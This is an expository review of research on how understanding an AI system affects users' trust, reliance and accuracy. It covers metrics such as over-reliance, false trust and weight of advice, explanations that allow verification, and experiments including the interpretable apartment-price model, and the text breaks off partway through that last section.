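# How understanding an AI system relates to trust, reliance and task performance

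## What understanding, trust and reliance mean and how they are measured

AI systems that answer questions, recommend decisions or write code are sometimes wrong, so users have to decide which outputs to act on. Many people expect users to decide better once they understand the system. This is one of the motives behind explainable AI, the research field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) say the field's working assumption is that transparency builds trust and leads people to rely on AI more. They found mixed evidence for this, and suspected that this was partly because researchers had measured different things and called all of them trust. Researchers also use the word "understanding" for at least as many different things.

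In an experiment by Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), reported in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, 318 participants studied either game theory or Python programming for up to about two hours. Two thirds of them could consult OpenAI's chatbot model GPT-4o at every stage except the final exam. Suppose one of these students solves a game-theory problem correctly, then asks the chatbot and switches to its wrong answer. What would the student have needed to know to avoid this mistake?

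GPT-4o made mistakes in game theory but answered almost all the Python problems in the same experiment correctly. A student who knew this error boundary (the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong) would have checked its game-theory answers more closely than its Python answers. It might also have helped to know why the chatbot gave a particular answer, for instance that it had misread a payoff. A student who knew game theory well enough could have found the error by working through the solution, without knowing anything about chatbots. Of the 158 game-theory students with access to the chatbot, Yi and colleagues classed 24 as having found and corrected its errors, and 47 as having adopted its answers with little reasoning of their own.

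### Testing what a user understands

A user may understand how the system generally behaves, why it produced a particular output, or the work produced with its help, and each kind of understanding needs a separate test.

A user's mental model of a system is their beliefs about what it does, how it does it and when it fails. Researchers test it by showing the user new inputs and asking what the system will output. A system's simulatability is how well people can predict its outputs. A high score can reflect knowledge of the subject rather than of the system. If a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, someone who knows the subject but has never seen the system can predict 80 outputs by giving the correct answers. Only the other 20 questions show whether the user has learned anything about this system in particular.

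Researchers can also ask people to locate the errors. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025), learners studied with a chatbot that made factual mistakes. Every response had a button for reporting problems, and learners earned a small bonus for reports. They could also use an online textbook and a search engine alongside the chat. They still had only about a 15 percent chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News. This figure doesn't show why errors went unreported. Learners could miss an error because they didn't expect chatbots to err on that topic or because they didn't know the topic, and a few may have noticed something odd but not reported it.

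To measure whether a user knows why a model produced a particular output, researchers need to test the user's predictions against the model itself. Suppose a model rejects a loan application because the applicant's income is too low. A user who understands this should predict that a higher income would reverse the decision, and researchers can check by running the altered application through the model. An explanation prepares the user for this test only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes the process that actually produced the output. Many explanations are instead meant to show why the output is correct. A mathematical proof can do this even if the model reached its answer another way, so a reader can follow the proof without learning anything about the model.

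A quiz is the natural way to test whether people understand the work they produce with AI. To measure code comprehension, a programmer who has built something with an AI tool is asked what the code contains, what it does and how a given change would alter it. In the experiment by Yi and colleagues, the exam tested students' understanding of their coursework in a similar way, because they all took it without the chatbot. Students who had mostly copied during the assignment did little better on the exam than students who had never had a chatbot.

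Many researchers skip such tests and ask people how well they think they understand. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, published between 2020 and 2025, in which people made decisions with AI advice. Four of the 22 recorded understanding, which the review classes as a subjective rating, and its list of objective measures includes no test of understanding. This gap makes it hard to tell whether understanding improves reliance, because a student whom a chatbot has talked out of a right answer may sincerely report that its explanation made sense.

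### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Scharowski and colleagues, and Raees and Papangelis, take their definition of trust from older research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is what the person then does. Lee and See linked trust to reliance using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Understanding is among the beliefs at the start of this chain, several steps before behaviour.

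Lee and See sorted the information that supports trust into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Performance and process correspond roughly to the system's general behaviour and the reasons for its outputs. None of the three corresponds to understanding the work the system produces. Chatbots and coding tools, unlike autopilots, produce text that users can study, and a user who can check that text has less need to trust the system. Lee and See's view of trust also fits poorly with the popular claim. They argued that trust matters because automation has become too complex for people to understand completely, and that it guides people's reliance where their understanding is incomplete.

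Parasuraman and Riley introduced the standard terms for problems with reliance in a 1997 paper on how people use automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads operators to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

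Parasuraman and Riley observed that false alarms commonly cause disuse, because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without accounting for how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour of operation out of 1,000, and the alarm catches every fault but also sounds in one of every 100 healthy hours. Operators will then hear about ten false alarms for each true one, so ignoring the alarm is an understandable mistake.

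Trust and reliance usually go together, but either can occur without the other. Lee and See give the example of an operator who trusts an automated controller and intends to use it but has no time to engage it. A person may also rely on a system they have little trust in because they have no alternative. Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and others in which people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally.

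Lee and See call trust calibrated when its level matches what the system can do. They also ask for resolution, meaning that a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust, and specificity, meaning that trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time. Both matter for chatbots. A student whose trust in GPT-4o matched its average accuracy across both courses would have trusted it too much in game theory and too little in Python.

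### Right and wrong acceptances

When a task has right and wrong answers, researchers can measure reliance by counting. Over-reliance is accepting an output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting right outputs and rejecting or correcting wrong ones, which requires being able to tell them apart.

Say an AI gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. The user accepts 76 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. Over-reliance is then 14 out of 20 wrong answers, or 70%, and under-reliance is 4 out of 80 right answers, or 5%. The same 14 mistakes make up about 16% of the 90 answers the user accepted, a share that *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) named false trust.

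In another case, the AI is right only half the time, but the user still accepts 95% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones.

| | AI right on 80 of 100 | AI right on 100 of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 of 80 | 95 of 100 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 of 20 | 70 of 100 |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 70% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 5% |
| False trust | 14 of 90 (16%) | 70 of 165 (42%) |

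False trust has risen from 16% to 42% although the user behaves exactly as before. In general, if the AI is right with probability p, over-reliance is o and under-reliance is u, then

false trust = o(1 − p) / [o(1 − p) + (1 − u)p].

False trust depends on the AI's accuracy, so two experiments with AIs of different accuracy will produce different false trust rates even for identical users. Someone who accepts every answer has a false trust rate equal to the AI's error rate, which is 20% in the first case and 50% in the second. The user in the example does only a little better each time. False trust is still useful in practice because it measures how often an accepted answer is wrong. Over-reliance and under-reliance are better measures of whether an explanation or a training course has changed how people judge answers. A reader needs both, because a user can bring over-reliance to zero by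 rejecting everything, or under-reliance to zero by accepting everything.

Complementary performance means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. In the first case above, the AI alone scores 80. If each question has one correct answer, the user loses 4 points by rejecting right answers and can gain points only by replacing the 6 rejected wrong answers with correct ones. The pair therefore scores at most 82, and the user has to correct at least 5 of those 6 answers for the pair to beat the AI alone.

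People assisted by AI often do better than they did alone but still fall short of this standard. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. By the published counts, the AI was right in 473 of the 521 cases the physicians first got right and in 171 of those they first got wrong, for a total of 644 out of 736, or 87.5%. The physicians would have scored about five points higher by copying every AI answer.

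Copying this AI's answers would have been the best strategy on the exam questions, which shows why researchers separate appropriate reliance from performance. Raees and Papangelis point out that people who accept every recommendation from a very accurate system may score well without judging whether any of them are correct. They will also repeat every error the system makes, and they have no way of noticing if it is weaker on the next set of cases.

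### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The counts so far leave out what the user thought before the AI answered. Researchers measure the AI's influence on the user in several ways, some of which require that information.

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's output. It is 90% in the first case above. But it also counts answers the person would have given without the AI. Suppose one user initially disagrees with the AI on 40 of 100 questions and switches to its answer on 30 of them, while another disagrees on 12 and switches on 2. Both have an agreement rate of 90%. The switching rate, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the user adopts the AI's answer, is 75% for the first user and 17% for the second.

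For numerical estimates there is a graded version. The weight of advice is the distance the user moves, divided by the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − initial estimate| / |advice − initial estimate|.

Someone who guesses that a flat costs 200,000 euros, hears 300,000 from the AI and settles on 250,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the user ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it. It is undefined when the initial guess equals the advice.

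None of these measures shows whether the AI's influence improved the user's decisions. A switching rate of 75% is excellent if the AI was right in those disagreements and alarming if it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues therefore introduced two rates in 2023 that separate these cases. Relative AI reliance is how often users switched to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Chanda and colleagues found a relative AI reliance of 64.3% and a relative self-reliance of 64.6% for the physicians in their study. The physicians thus made the wrong choice in roughly a third of each type of case, but their decisions improved overall because the AI could have corrected them in 171 cases and misled them in only 48.

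Two research traditions have developed around this difference, and their figures can't be compared directly. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, ten of the 22 experiments measured reliance by the final decision alone, ten used the rates based on initial disagreement, and two measured whether the AI's influence on the user helped or harmed. Suppose a user makes a mistake, sees the AI make the same mistake, and keeps the answer. This is over-reliance when measured by the final decision, but the disagreement rates exclude it because the user and the AI did not initially disagree. Papers also calculate "over-reliance" differently. The review's formula counts only right answers that users changed to wrong ones and divides by all initial disagreements, while the worked example above divides by all wrong outputs. Readers therefore need to check the denominators before comparing percentages.

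Measures of switching also require people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, a procedure used in 20 of the 22 experiments. Outside a laboratory, few people write down their own solution before they open a chatbot, and those who do have probably thought harder about the problem. Measuring reliance this way may therefore make it look more appropriate than it is in everyday use.

### Why questionnaires and behaviour can disagree

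Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments. Lai and Tan had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and reported that certain explanations increased trust, which they defined as the percentage of cases in which people followed the machine. Cheng and colleagues showed people how an algorithm decided on university admissions. The participants understood the algorithm better afterwards, but their trust, as measured by a questionnaire, stayed the same. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because Lai and Tan measured reliance. Their participants might also have shown no change on a trust questionnaire.

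Trust ratings don't always match reliance, partly because a questionnaire typically yields one rating for the whole system, while reliance happens case by case. The user in the worked example might rate the AI highly, which would be reasonable for a system that is right 80% of the time, but the rating wouldn't show that the same user accepts 70% of its errors. Circumstances such as workload, self-confidence and what is at stake also affect reliance. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of chatbots that ask clarifying questions, cites earlier work in which features of the task changed people's reliance but not their reported trust. It also cites experiments in which prompting people to deliberate reduced over-reliance, but participants liked the experience less, so a designer going by satisfaction ratings would have dropped the prompts.

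Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Their evidence is limited, since 20 of the 22 experiments recruited lay people or crowd workers, seven used a simulated AI, and nearly all the tasks had a short list of possible answers. But the conclusion hardly depends on the sample, because a single attitude score lacks the information needed to measure over-reliance and under-reliance. Questionnaires are still the right way to measure the attitudes themselves, and trust may well determine whether a person opens the system at all.

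Behavioural measures are also hard to apply to conversations with a chatbot. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that a chat often has no single moment when the user accepts or rejects the AI's output. An answer can be partly right, and the user may keep its outline but discard its facts. For advice about a career or a relationship, there may be no correct answer to score against. They suggest judging reliance by whether users reach their goals, though by that standard a person who followed sound advice and had bad luck would count as over-relying. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) adds that nobody can in practice design a separate outcome measure for every use, from academic writing to trip planning.

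Ibrahim and colleagues also propose comparing the chatbot's text with the user's final version to measure how much of it the user kept. This works on ordinary documents and doesn't require the researcher to know the right answer. But it gives the same score to a programmer who read every line and found the code sound as to one who pasted it unread. Planting errors in the output would distinguish the two, but only on a task where the researcher already knows the right answer.

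## Why better understanding could raise or lower reliance

A user who knows that an AI is right 80% of the time still doesn't know which of its answers to accept. Suppose an AI answers 100 tax questions, 70 about salaries and 30 about foreign income. It gets 95% of the salary questions right but only 45% of the foreign-income questions, which comes to 80 right answers. Working alone, the user would get 70% of each kind right.

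Someone who knows only the two averages should accept every answer, because 80 is higher than 70. A more cautious user who accepts half the answers at random scores 75. A user who knows the error boundary accepts the salary answers, works out the foreign-income answers alone and scores 87.5.

| What the user does | Salary questions right | Foreign-income questions right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
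| Accepts everything | 66.5 | 13.5 | 80 |
| Accepts half at random | 57.75 | 17.25 | 75 |
| Overrides 30 answers at random | 61.25 | 15.75 | 77 |
| Overrides the 30 foreign-income answers | 66.5 | 21 | 87.5 |

The users in the bottom two rows rely on the AI equally often, but their scores differ by 10.5 points. That gain comes entirely from better judging when to rely on the AI, so a general increase or decrease in trust could not have produced it.

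Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, calculated how much accuracy can vary at the same level of reliance for yes-or-no decisions, where overriding a wrong answer always gives the right one. If an AI is right on 7 of 10 decisions and a person follows 7 of its recommendations, the final score can be anything from 4 to 10. They also showed that when the AI's accuracy is *a*, a person who follows a share of its recommendations smaller than 2*a* − 1 will always do worse than the AI alone. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, this limit is 80%, so a warning that leads people to reject a quarter of its answers makes them less accurate than the AI alone, even if they catch every error.

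From experience, people learn some of the conditions under which a system fails. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but can fail on snowy landscapes. Experienced photographers override it there, and they can do this without knowing how the camera calculates the exposure.

A user who knows where the AI is reliable will still accept some wrong answers and redo some right ones. The tax user accepts 3.5 wrong salary answers and redoes 13.5 foreign-income answers that were already right. A user who could recognise every wrong answer and correctly redo 70% of them would score 94. Recognising them takes time and an understanding of the tax questions themselves.

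### When checking is worth the cost

Whether to spend that time is a matter of costs and benefits. Checking an answer pays when

(chance of error) × (chance that the check catches and fixes it) × (cost of the error) > cost of checking.

Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time, a check catches and fixes 75% of errors, and an uncaught error costs $10. Each check therefore saves an average of 0.2 × 0.75 × $10 = $1.50. A sensible user makes the check if it costs $1 and skips it if it costs $2, even though skipping it means accepting some wrong answers.

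Knowing the error boundary changes this calculation. In the tax example, a check on a foreign-income answer is worth 0.55 × 0.75 × $10, or about $4.10, and a check on a salary answer is worth less than 40 cents. At $2 a check, the user should check only the 30 foreign-income answers. Errors and checks then cost about $136, compared with $200 for accepting everything and $250 for checking everything.

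An explanation can help by making the check cheaper or more effective. If it cuts the cost from $2 to $1, the user starts checking and gains 50 cents per answer on average. If the cost stays at $2 but the check now catches every error, the check is worth exactly $2 and the user gains nothing. Reading the explanation also takes time. If that time is worth 60 cents, a $1 check costs $1.60 in total, which is more than the $1.50 it saves on average, and the user is better off accepting the answer without reading the explanation or checking.

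An explanation can also change the user's estimate of the chance of error. A fluent explanation might convince them that the chance is 5% when it is 20%. They would then skip even the $1 check, and over-reliance would rise although the AI had not changed.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why many experiments had found no benefit from explanations. They argued that people choose between doing the task alone, verifying the AI's answer and simply relying on it, and that the explanations in those experiments had not made verifying any easier. For instance, reading an explanation of an answer to a reading-comprehension question takes about as much effort as reading the passage. Other researchers had attributed the lack of benefit to cognitive biases, such as anchoring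 on the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that explanations would reduce over-reliance most when the task was hard and the explanation easy to check, and their maze experiments supported this.

Real users have only a rough sense of these quantities. Ibrahim and colleagues describe reliance as depending on how likely people think the model is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and the stakes. They add that people may accept the output without verifying it when a task demands more attention than they have. Advertising can distort people's beliefs about how likely the model is to be right. *When Should Users Check?*, a 2025 paper on AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, warns that optimistic messages based on benchmark scores can lead users to check less or stop checking.

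A reader who can't easily check an answer may ignore it rather than trust it unchecked. In the model in *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), once checking takes more than a certain amount of effort, it is never the best choice, and readers choose only between trusting the AI and ignoring it. An explanation of a single answer then helps them little unless it brings the effort back below that level.

Checks also vary in thoroughness. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes that a quick look catches obvious errors, while catching deeper ones requires redoing the calculation or asking an expert. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) concludes from a model of this kind that a better AI need not lead to better work. Suppose each further minute of checking catches about a tenth of the remaining errors, a minute costs $1 and an error costs $100. The user should stop when the remaining chance of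 error is 10%, because another minute would then save only about $1. If the AI is wrong 40% of the time, this takes about 14 minutes. If it is wrong 20% of the time, it takes about 7 minutes, and the user again stops at 10%. The user spends less time checking the better AI, but just as many errors get through. If explanations, sources or tests let each minute catch a fifth of the remaining errors, the user stops at 5% instead.

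In this model, trusting the AI too much costs more than trusting it too little by the same factor. When the true error rate is 40%, a user who thinks it is 20% loses about $3 per task compared with someone who knows the true rate, while a user who thinks it is 80% loses about $2. These figures are derived from the model, and the paper's own tests used AI reviewers rather than people.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

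Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. On this view, whether an explanation is faithful to the process that produced the answer hardly matters for a single decision.

In their main example, an AI says that there is a way through a maze, and the user can't confirm this without solving the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the user can check whether it crosses a wall, which is quicker than finding a path. The user can then accept the correct paths and solve only the mazes where the AI failed. Together, the user and the AI can do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the user.

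Most explanations that researchers have tested don't let the user verify the AI's answer. A common type highlights the words or numbers that most influenced the model. In one of Fok and Weld's two examples, an AI answers the question of where Einstein was born and highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, so the user can confirm the answer from the highlight. In the other, an AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights praise for the special effects. The highlight may accurately show what influenced the model, but the review may go on to call the film terrible, so the user still has to read all of it.

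To support their claim, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation let the person verify the AI's recommendation, the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's recommendation and confidence score without an explanation had produced the same benefit. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves after the results were known, and five successes are too few to rule out other causes, such as easier tasks.

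They acknowledge several limits to verification:

- A check may work in only one direction. A path that runs through a wall shows that the AI's solution is wrong, but there may still be another way out.
- A path to one exit doesn't show that this exit is the nearest. To check that, the user would need to see the shortest path to every exit.
- The AI may give a believable reason for a wrong answer, or a bad reason for a right one. In the second case the user may reject a correct answer, and even a user who avoids this mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch.
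- Some outcomes are partly a matter of chance. Nobody can verify a prediction that a defendant will commit another crime, however clear the explanation.

Verification also depends on what the user knows. A worked solution lets a student check a chatbot's answer to a game theory problem only if the student can follow each step. The same explanation may therefore reduce over-reliance in a strong student and increase it in a weak one, who notices only that the explanation looks thorough.

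Fok and Weld's argument covers single decisions. They accept that faithful explanations may help people build a better mental model of an AI over time, or help developers find its faults. A user who learns from many explanations that a model ignores the second half of a review has learned part of its error boundary. That could improve the user's later decisions even if none of the explanations let the user verify an answer.

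### Relying at the wrong rate or on the wrong answers

Appropriate reliance is usually defined by the outcomes of people's decisions. Fok and Weld object that this can penalise sensible choices. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should follow the AI, but the definition counts this as a mistake whenever the AI is wrong. They would instead call reliance appropriate when a person follows whichever is more likely to be right, themselves or the AI, given what the person knows at the time.

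Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this idea into a measurement. They measure reliance by the switching rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's answer. They compare the person's score in those cases with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it as well as possible.

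Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 40 yes-or-no questions, 20 about contracts and 20 about local customs. The AI is right on 16 of the contract questions and 6 of the customs questions. The person would get 22 right by always following the AI and 18 by always keeping their own answers. The baseline is the better of these, 22. An ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on contracts and keep their own answers on customs, getting 16 + 14 = 30 right, 8 more than the baseline.

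Suppose a person follows the AI 30 times and gets 23 questions right. The best score possible when following it 30 times is 26, which is 4 points below the overall best of 30. Guo and colleagues call these 4 points reliance loss, because they come from following the AI too often. They call the 3 points between 26 and 23 discrimination loss, because they come from following it on the wrong questions. They divide both losses by the 8 available points, giving 50% and 37.5%. A second person might follow the AI exactly 20 times, the ideal rate, but choose those 20 at random. This person has no reliance loss but gets only 20 right, fewer than someone who always copies the AI.

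A user with a large reliance loss needs a better idea of how good the AI is overall, while a user with a large discrimination loss needs help telling its good answers from its bad ones. A general warning or reassurance will not provide that help.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, Bansal and others had people answer logic questions from the American law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations brought no significant improvement, and Bansal and others suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their scores very little, so persuading them to trust it less would barely have helped. Following the AI on the wrong questions lowered their scores far more.

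The second experiment was Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by adding their judgement to the AI's, so no explanation could have produced much complementary performance. Still, telling participants how accurate the AI was helped them choose between its answers and their own more than highlighting the influential words did. This is puzzling, because the accuracy figure was the same for every review. Perhaps participants who knew the AI was usually right overrode it only when they felt sure of themselves.

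In the third experiment, people estimated whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own estimate before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Estimating first seems to have brought them closer to the right rate of reliance without helping them see when the AI was wrong.

The framework has weaknesses. When every question is different, researchers can only approximate the ideal score. Guo and colleagues mainly used an estimate that is too high, although they reached the same conclusions with a more cautious one. The method also applies only to a choice between two finished answers, so it doesn't describe someone who edits a chatbot's draft. Researchers also can't tell from discrimination loss whether people misjudged the AI or themselves.

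Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an ideal decision-maker who has the case's details and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. Such an explanation adds no new information, so it can help only by making existing information easier for people to use. The proof assumes that the ideal decision-maker knows how cases, predictions and outcomes are related, a perfect mental model that real users lack.

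They therefore recommend calculating the possible gain before running an experiment. In an example based on chest X-rays, making the best use of each patient's details would improve decisions by about 25% over treating every patient alike. The explanations alone carried much less information about who was ill, and showing similar past patients was more informative than listing the features that influenced the model.

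### What people infer from a few answers

The user in the tax example knew the error boundary, but real users have to guess it from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern of these guesses the human generalization function. It describes how seeing a model's answer to one question changes a person's belief about whether the model will answer another correctly.

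These guesses matter because people use a model where they expect it to work, so a more capable model can make more errors in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. Users soon discover that the first model can only do arithmetic, so they use it only for that and get no wrong answers. They see the second succeed at arithmetic and multivariable calculus and reasonably assume that it can do single-variable calculus too. If they ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong.

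Vafa and colleagues used an online survey to measure how people generalise. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers trained a small language model to pick pairs more likely to change people's minds. They ended up with 18,972 responses.

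People's revisions were predictable enough that the small model, given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, could tell them apart about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that knew only whether the first answer was correct. The small model also predicted that people would revise more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* reports that participants were good at predicting whether a person who got one question right would answer a related one correctly, but much worse at making the same prediction about language models.

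Vafa and colleagues scored eight language models on how well their successes and failures matched people's expectations. When unexpected errors and unexpected successes counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and the small model Alpaca the worst, 0.466. They also simulated a cautious user, who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure that it is right. For this user, Alpaca came first with 0.392 and GPT-4 last with 0.379, because people had become too confident in the more capable model.

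The reversal is small and rests on the small model's predictions of people's beliefs rather than on actual decisions. Participants also saw only one answer before revising, while regular users see hundreds. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, and some of their errors were on simple arithmetic that newer models handle easily. The reasoning applies to any model that makes errors where people don't expect them, but the ranking is weak evidence about today's models.

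In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest that people make these misjudgements because they assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. They gave ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Participants expected it to do worse on the problems that were harder for humans, and lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one. Someone with this belief may reject a very good system after one silly mistake, or trust it with easy tasks because it has managed difficult ones.

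Further experience may not correct the belief. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that people who reason this way will eventually use an AI for everything or for nothing, even when they would do better to use it for only one kind of task. This fits an earlier finding in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) that people expect an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In one of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, 34% of participants overused an AI presented as human-like, compared with 15% when the same AI was presented as a "black box". Removing a misleading comparison with people helped participants, although they learned nothing about how the system worked.

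### Four rival predictions

These theories lead to different expectations about what happens when users come to understand an AI system better.

| If understanding mainly ... | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| raises trust | more | more |
| removes awe | fewer | fewer |
| overloads attention | about the same | more |
| improves selection | more | fewer |

People may trust a system more once its workings seem familiar or its explanations sound sensible. They will then accept more good answers but also more bad ones. Understanding could also lower reliance if people use AI partly because it seems magical and that impression fades as they learn more. In both cases, users change how often they accept answers without getting better at judging them.

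A long explanation can overload users, leaving them less attention for checking the answer, so they may miss an error they would otherwise have caught. People get better at choosing which answers to rely on only if they learn where the AI fails or can check its work more easily. Knowing how a model works in general helps them choose only if they can use that knowledge to work out which answers are likely to be wrong.

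Performance alone can't distinguish between these predictions. In the tax example, a user who accepts half the AI's answers at random would improve from 75 to 80 by blindly accepting them all.

Better understanding can also raise reliance in some people while lowering it in others. Suppose everyone in a group accepts half of the tax answers at random, and an explanation then leads half of the group to accept every answer and the rest to accept none. The first half score 80 and the others 70, so the average stays at 75. An experiment that reported only the average would show no effect, although every participant had changed their behaviour.

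## Experiments that explained a predictive model to its users

Between 2018 and 2024, researchers tested these predictions mainly with predictive models, which take a fixed set of facts about a case and return a number or a category. Such a model might estimate an apartment's price from its size or classify a review as favourable or unfavourable. Most were far simpler than a chatbot, which made the experiments easier to control. Researchers could show people the whole formula, pick cases on which the model was wrong, and give two groups identical outputs with and without an explanation. The best-known results date from 2021. Later experiments, including two with factory workers and radiologists, confirmed some of these results and found conditions in which explanations work better.

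### One model shown in four ways

An experimenter can isolate the effect of understanding a model by keeping the model the same and changing only how much of it people see. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments that did this with 3,800 people recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants used a model to help them estimate the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side.

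The simplest version of the model used only two facts about an apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some participants its formula:

predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

An apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet therefore comes to $840,000. Another version of the model used six more facts, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same price after rounding. Four groups each saw one version, either as a clear model with its formula visible or as a black box. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about every apartment.

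In the first experiment, 1,250 participants practised on ten apartments and learned the true price of each. They then saw twelve new ones. Participants with a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The table shows the average results for the ten ordinary apartments among the twelve. Their average sale price was about $1.2 million.

| | Error in guessing the model's output | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error of own estimate |
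|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | | $331,000 |

People who saw the clear two-feature model guessed its output best, with little more than half the error of the group that saw the eight-feature black box. But they followed the model no more closely than others did, although on average participants would have done better by copying it. Every group with a model beat the group without one by $80,000 to $100,000, and seeing the formula did not increase this gain.

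The people who saw the eight-feature formula were the least accurate at guessing its output, behind even those who saw no formula. Calculating a sum with eight terms takes effort, and participants were paid a fixed $2.50 regardless of accuracy, so many may not have attempted it.

The last two apartments were unusual, and the model badly mispriced them. The researchers could see from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it at $1.5 million. The two clear-model groups valued it at $1.48 million and $1.38 million on average, and the two black-box groups at $1.36 million and $1.25 million. Seeing the formula raised people's estimates by about $125,000, bringing them closer to the model's overestimate.

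Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected the opposite. Anyone who reads the formula can work out that it adds $350,000 for a third bathroom, however small the apartment, and the researchers had used it this way to design the test. Participants had the same information, but to benefit from it they had to notice the odd layout and then ask whether the formula made sense for it.

The invented apartment had no true price, so the error in these estimates can't be measured. The other unusual apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at about $1.2 million. People with a model made larger errors in estimating its price than people without one, and those with a clear model made larger errors than those with a black box.

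A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth to match typical American ones, gave much the same results. The clear-model groups valued the three-bathroom apartment at $146,000 and $136,000, and the black-box groups at $132,000 and $122,000.

### Why the formula made errors harder to correct

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they saw any model, then revised their estimates. The weight of advice, or how far they moved towards the model's prediction, did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. People gave the black box's predictions about the same weight when the researchers attributed them to a human expert.

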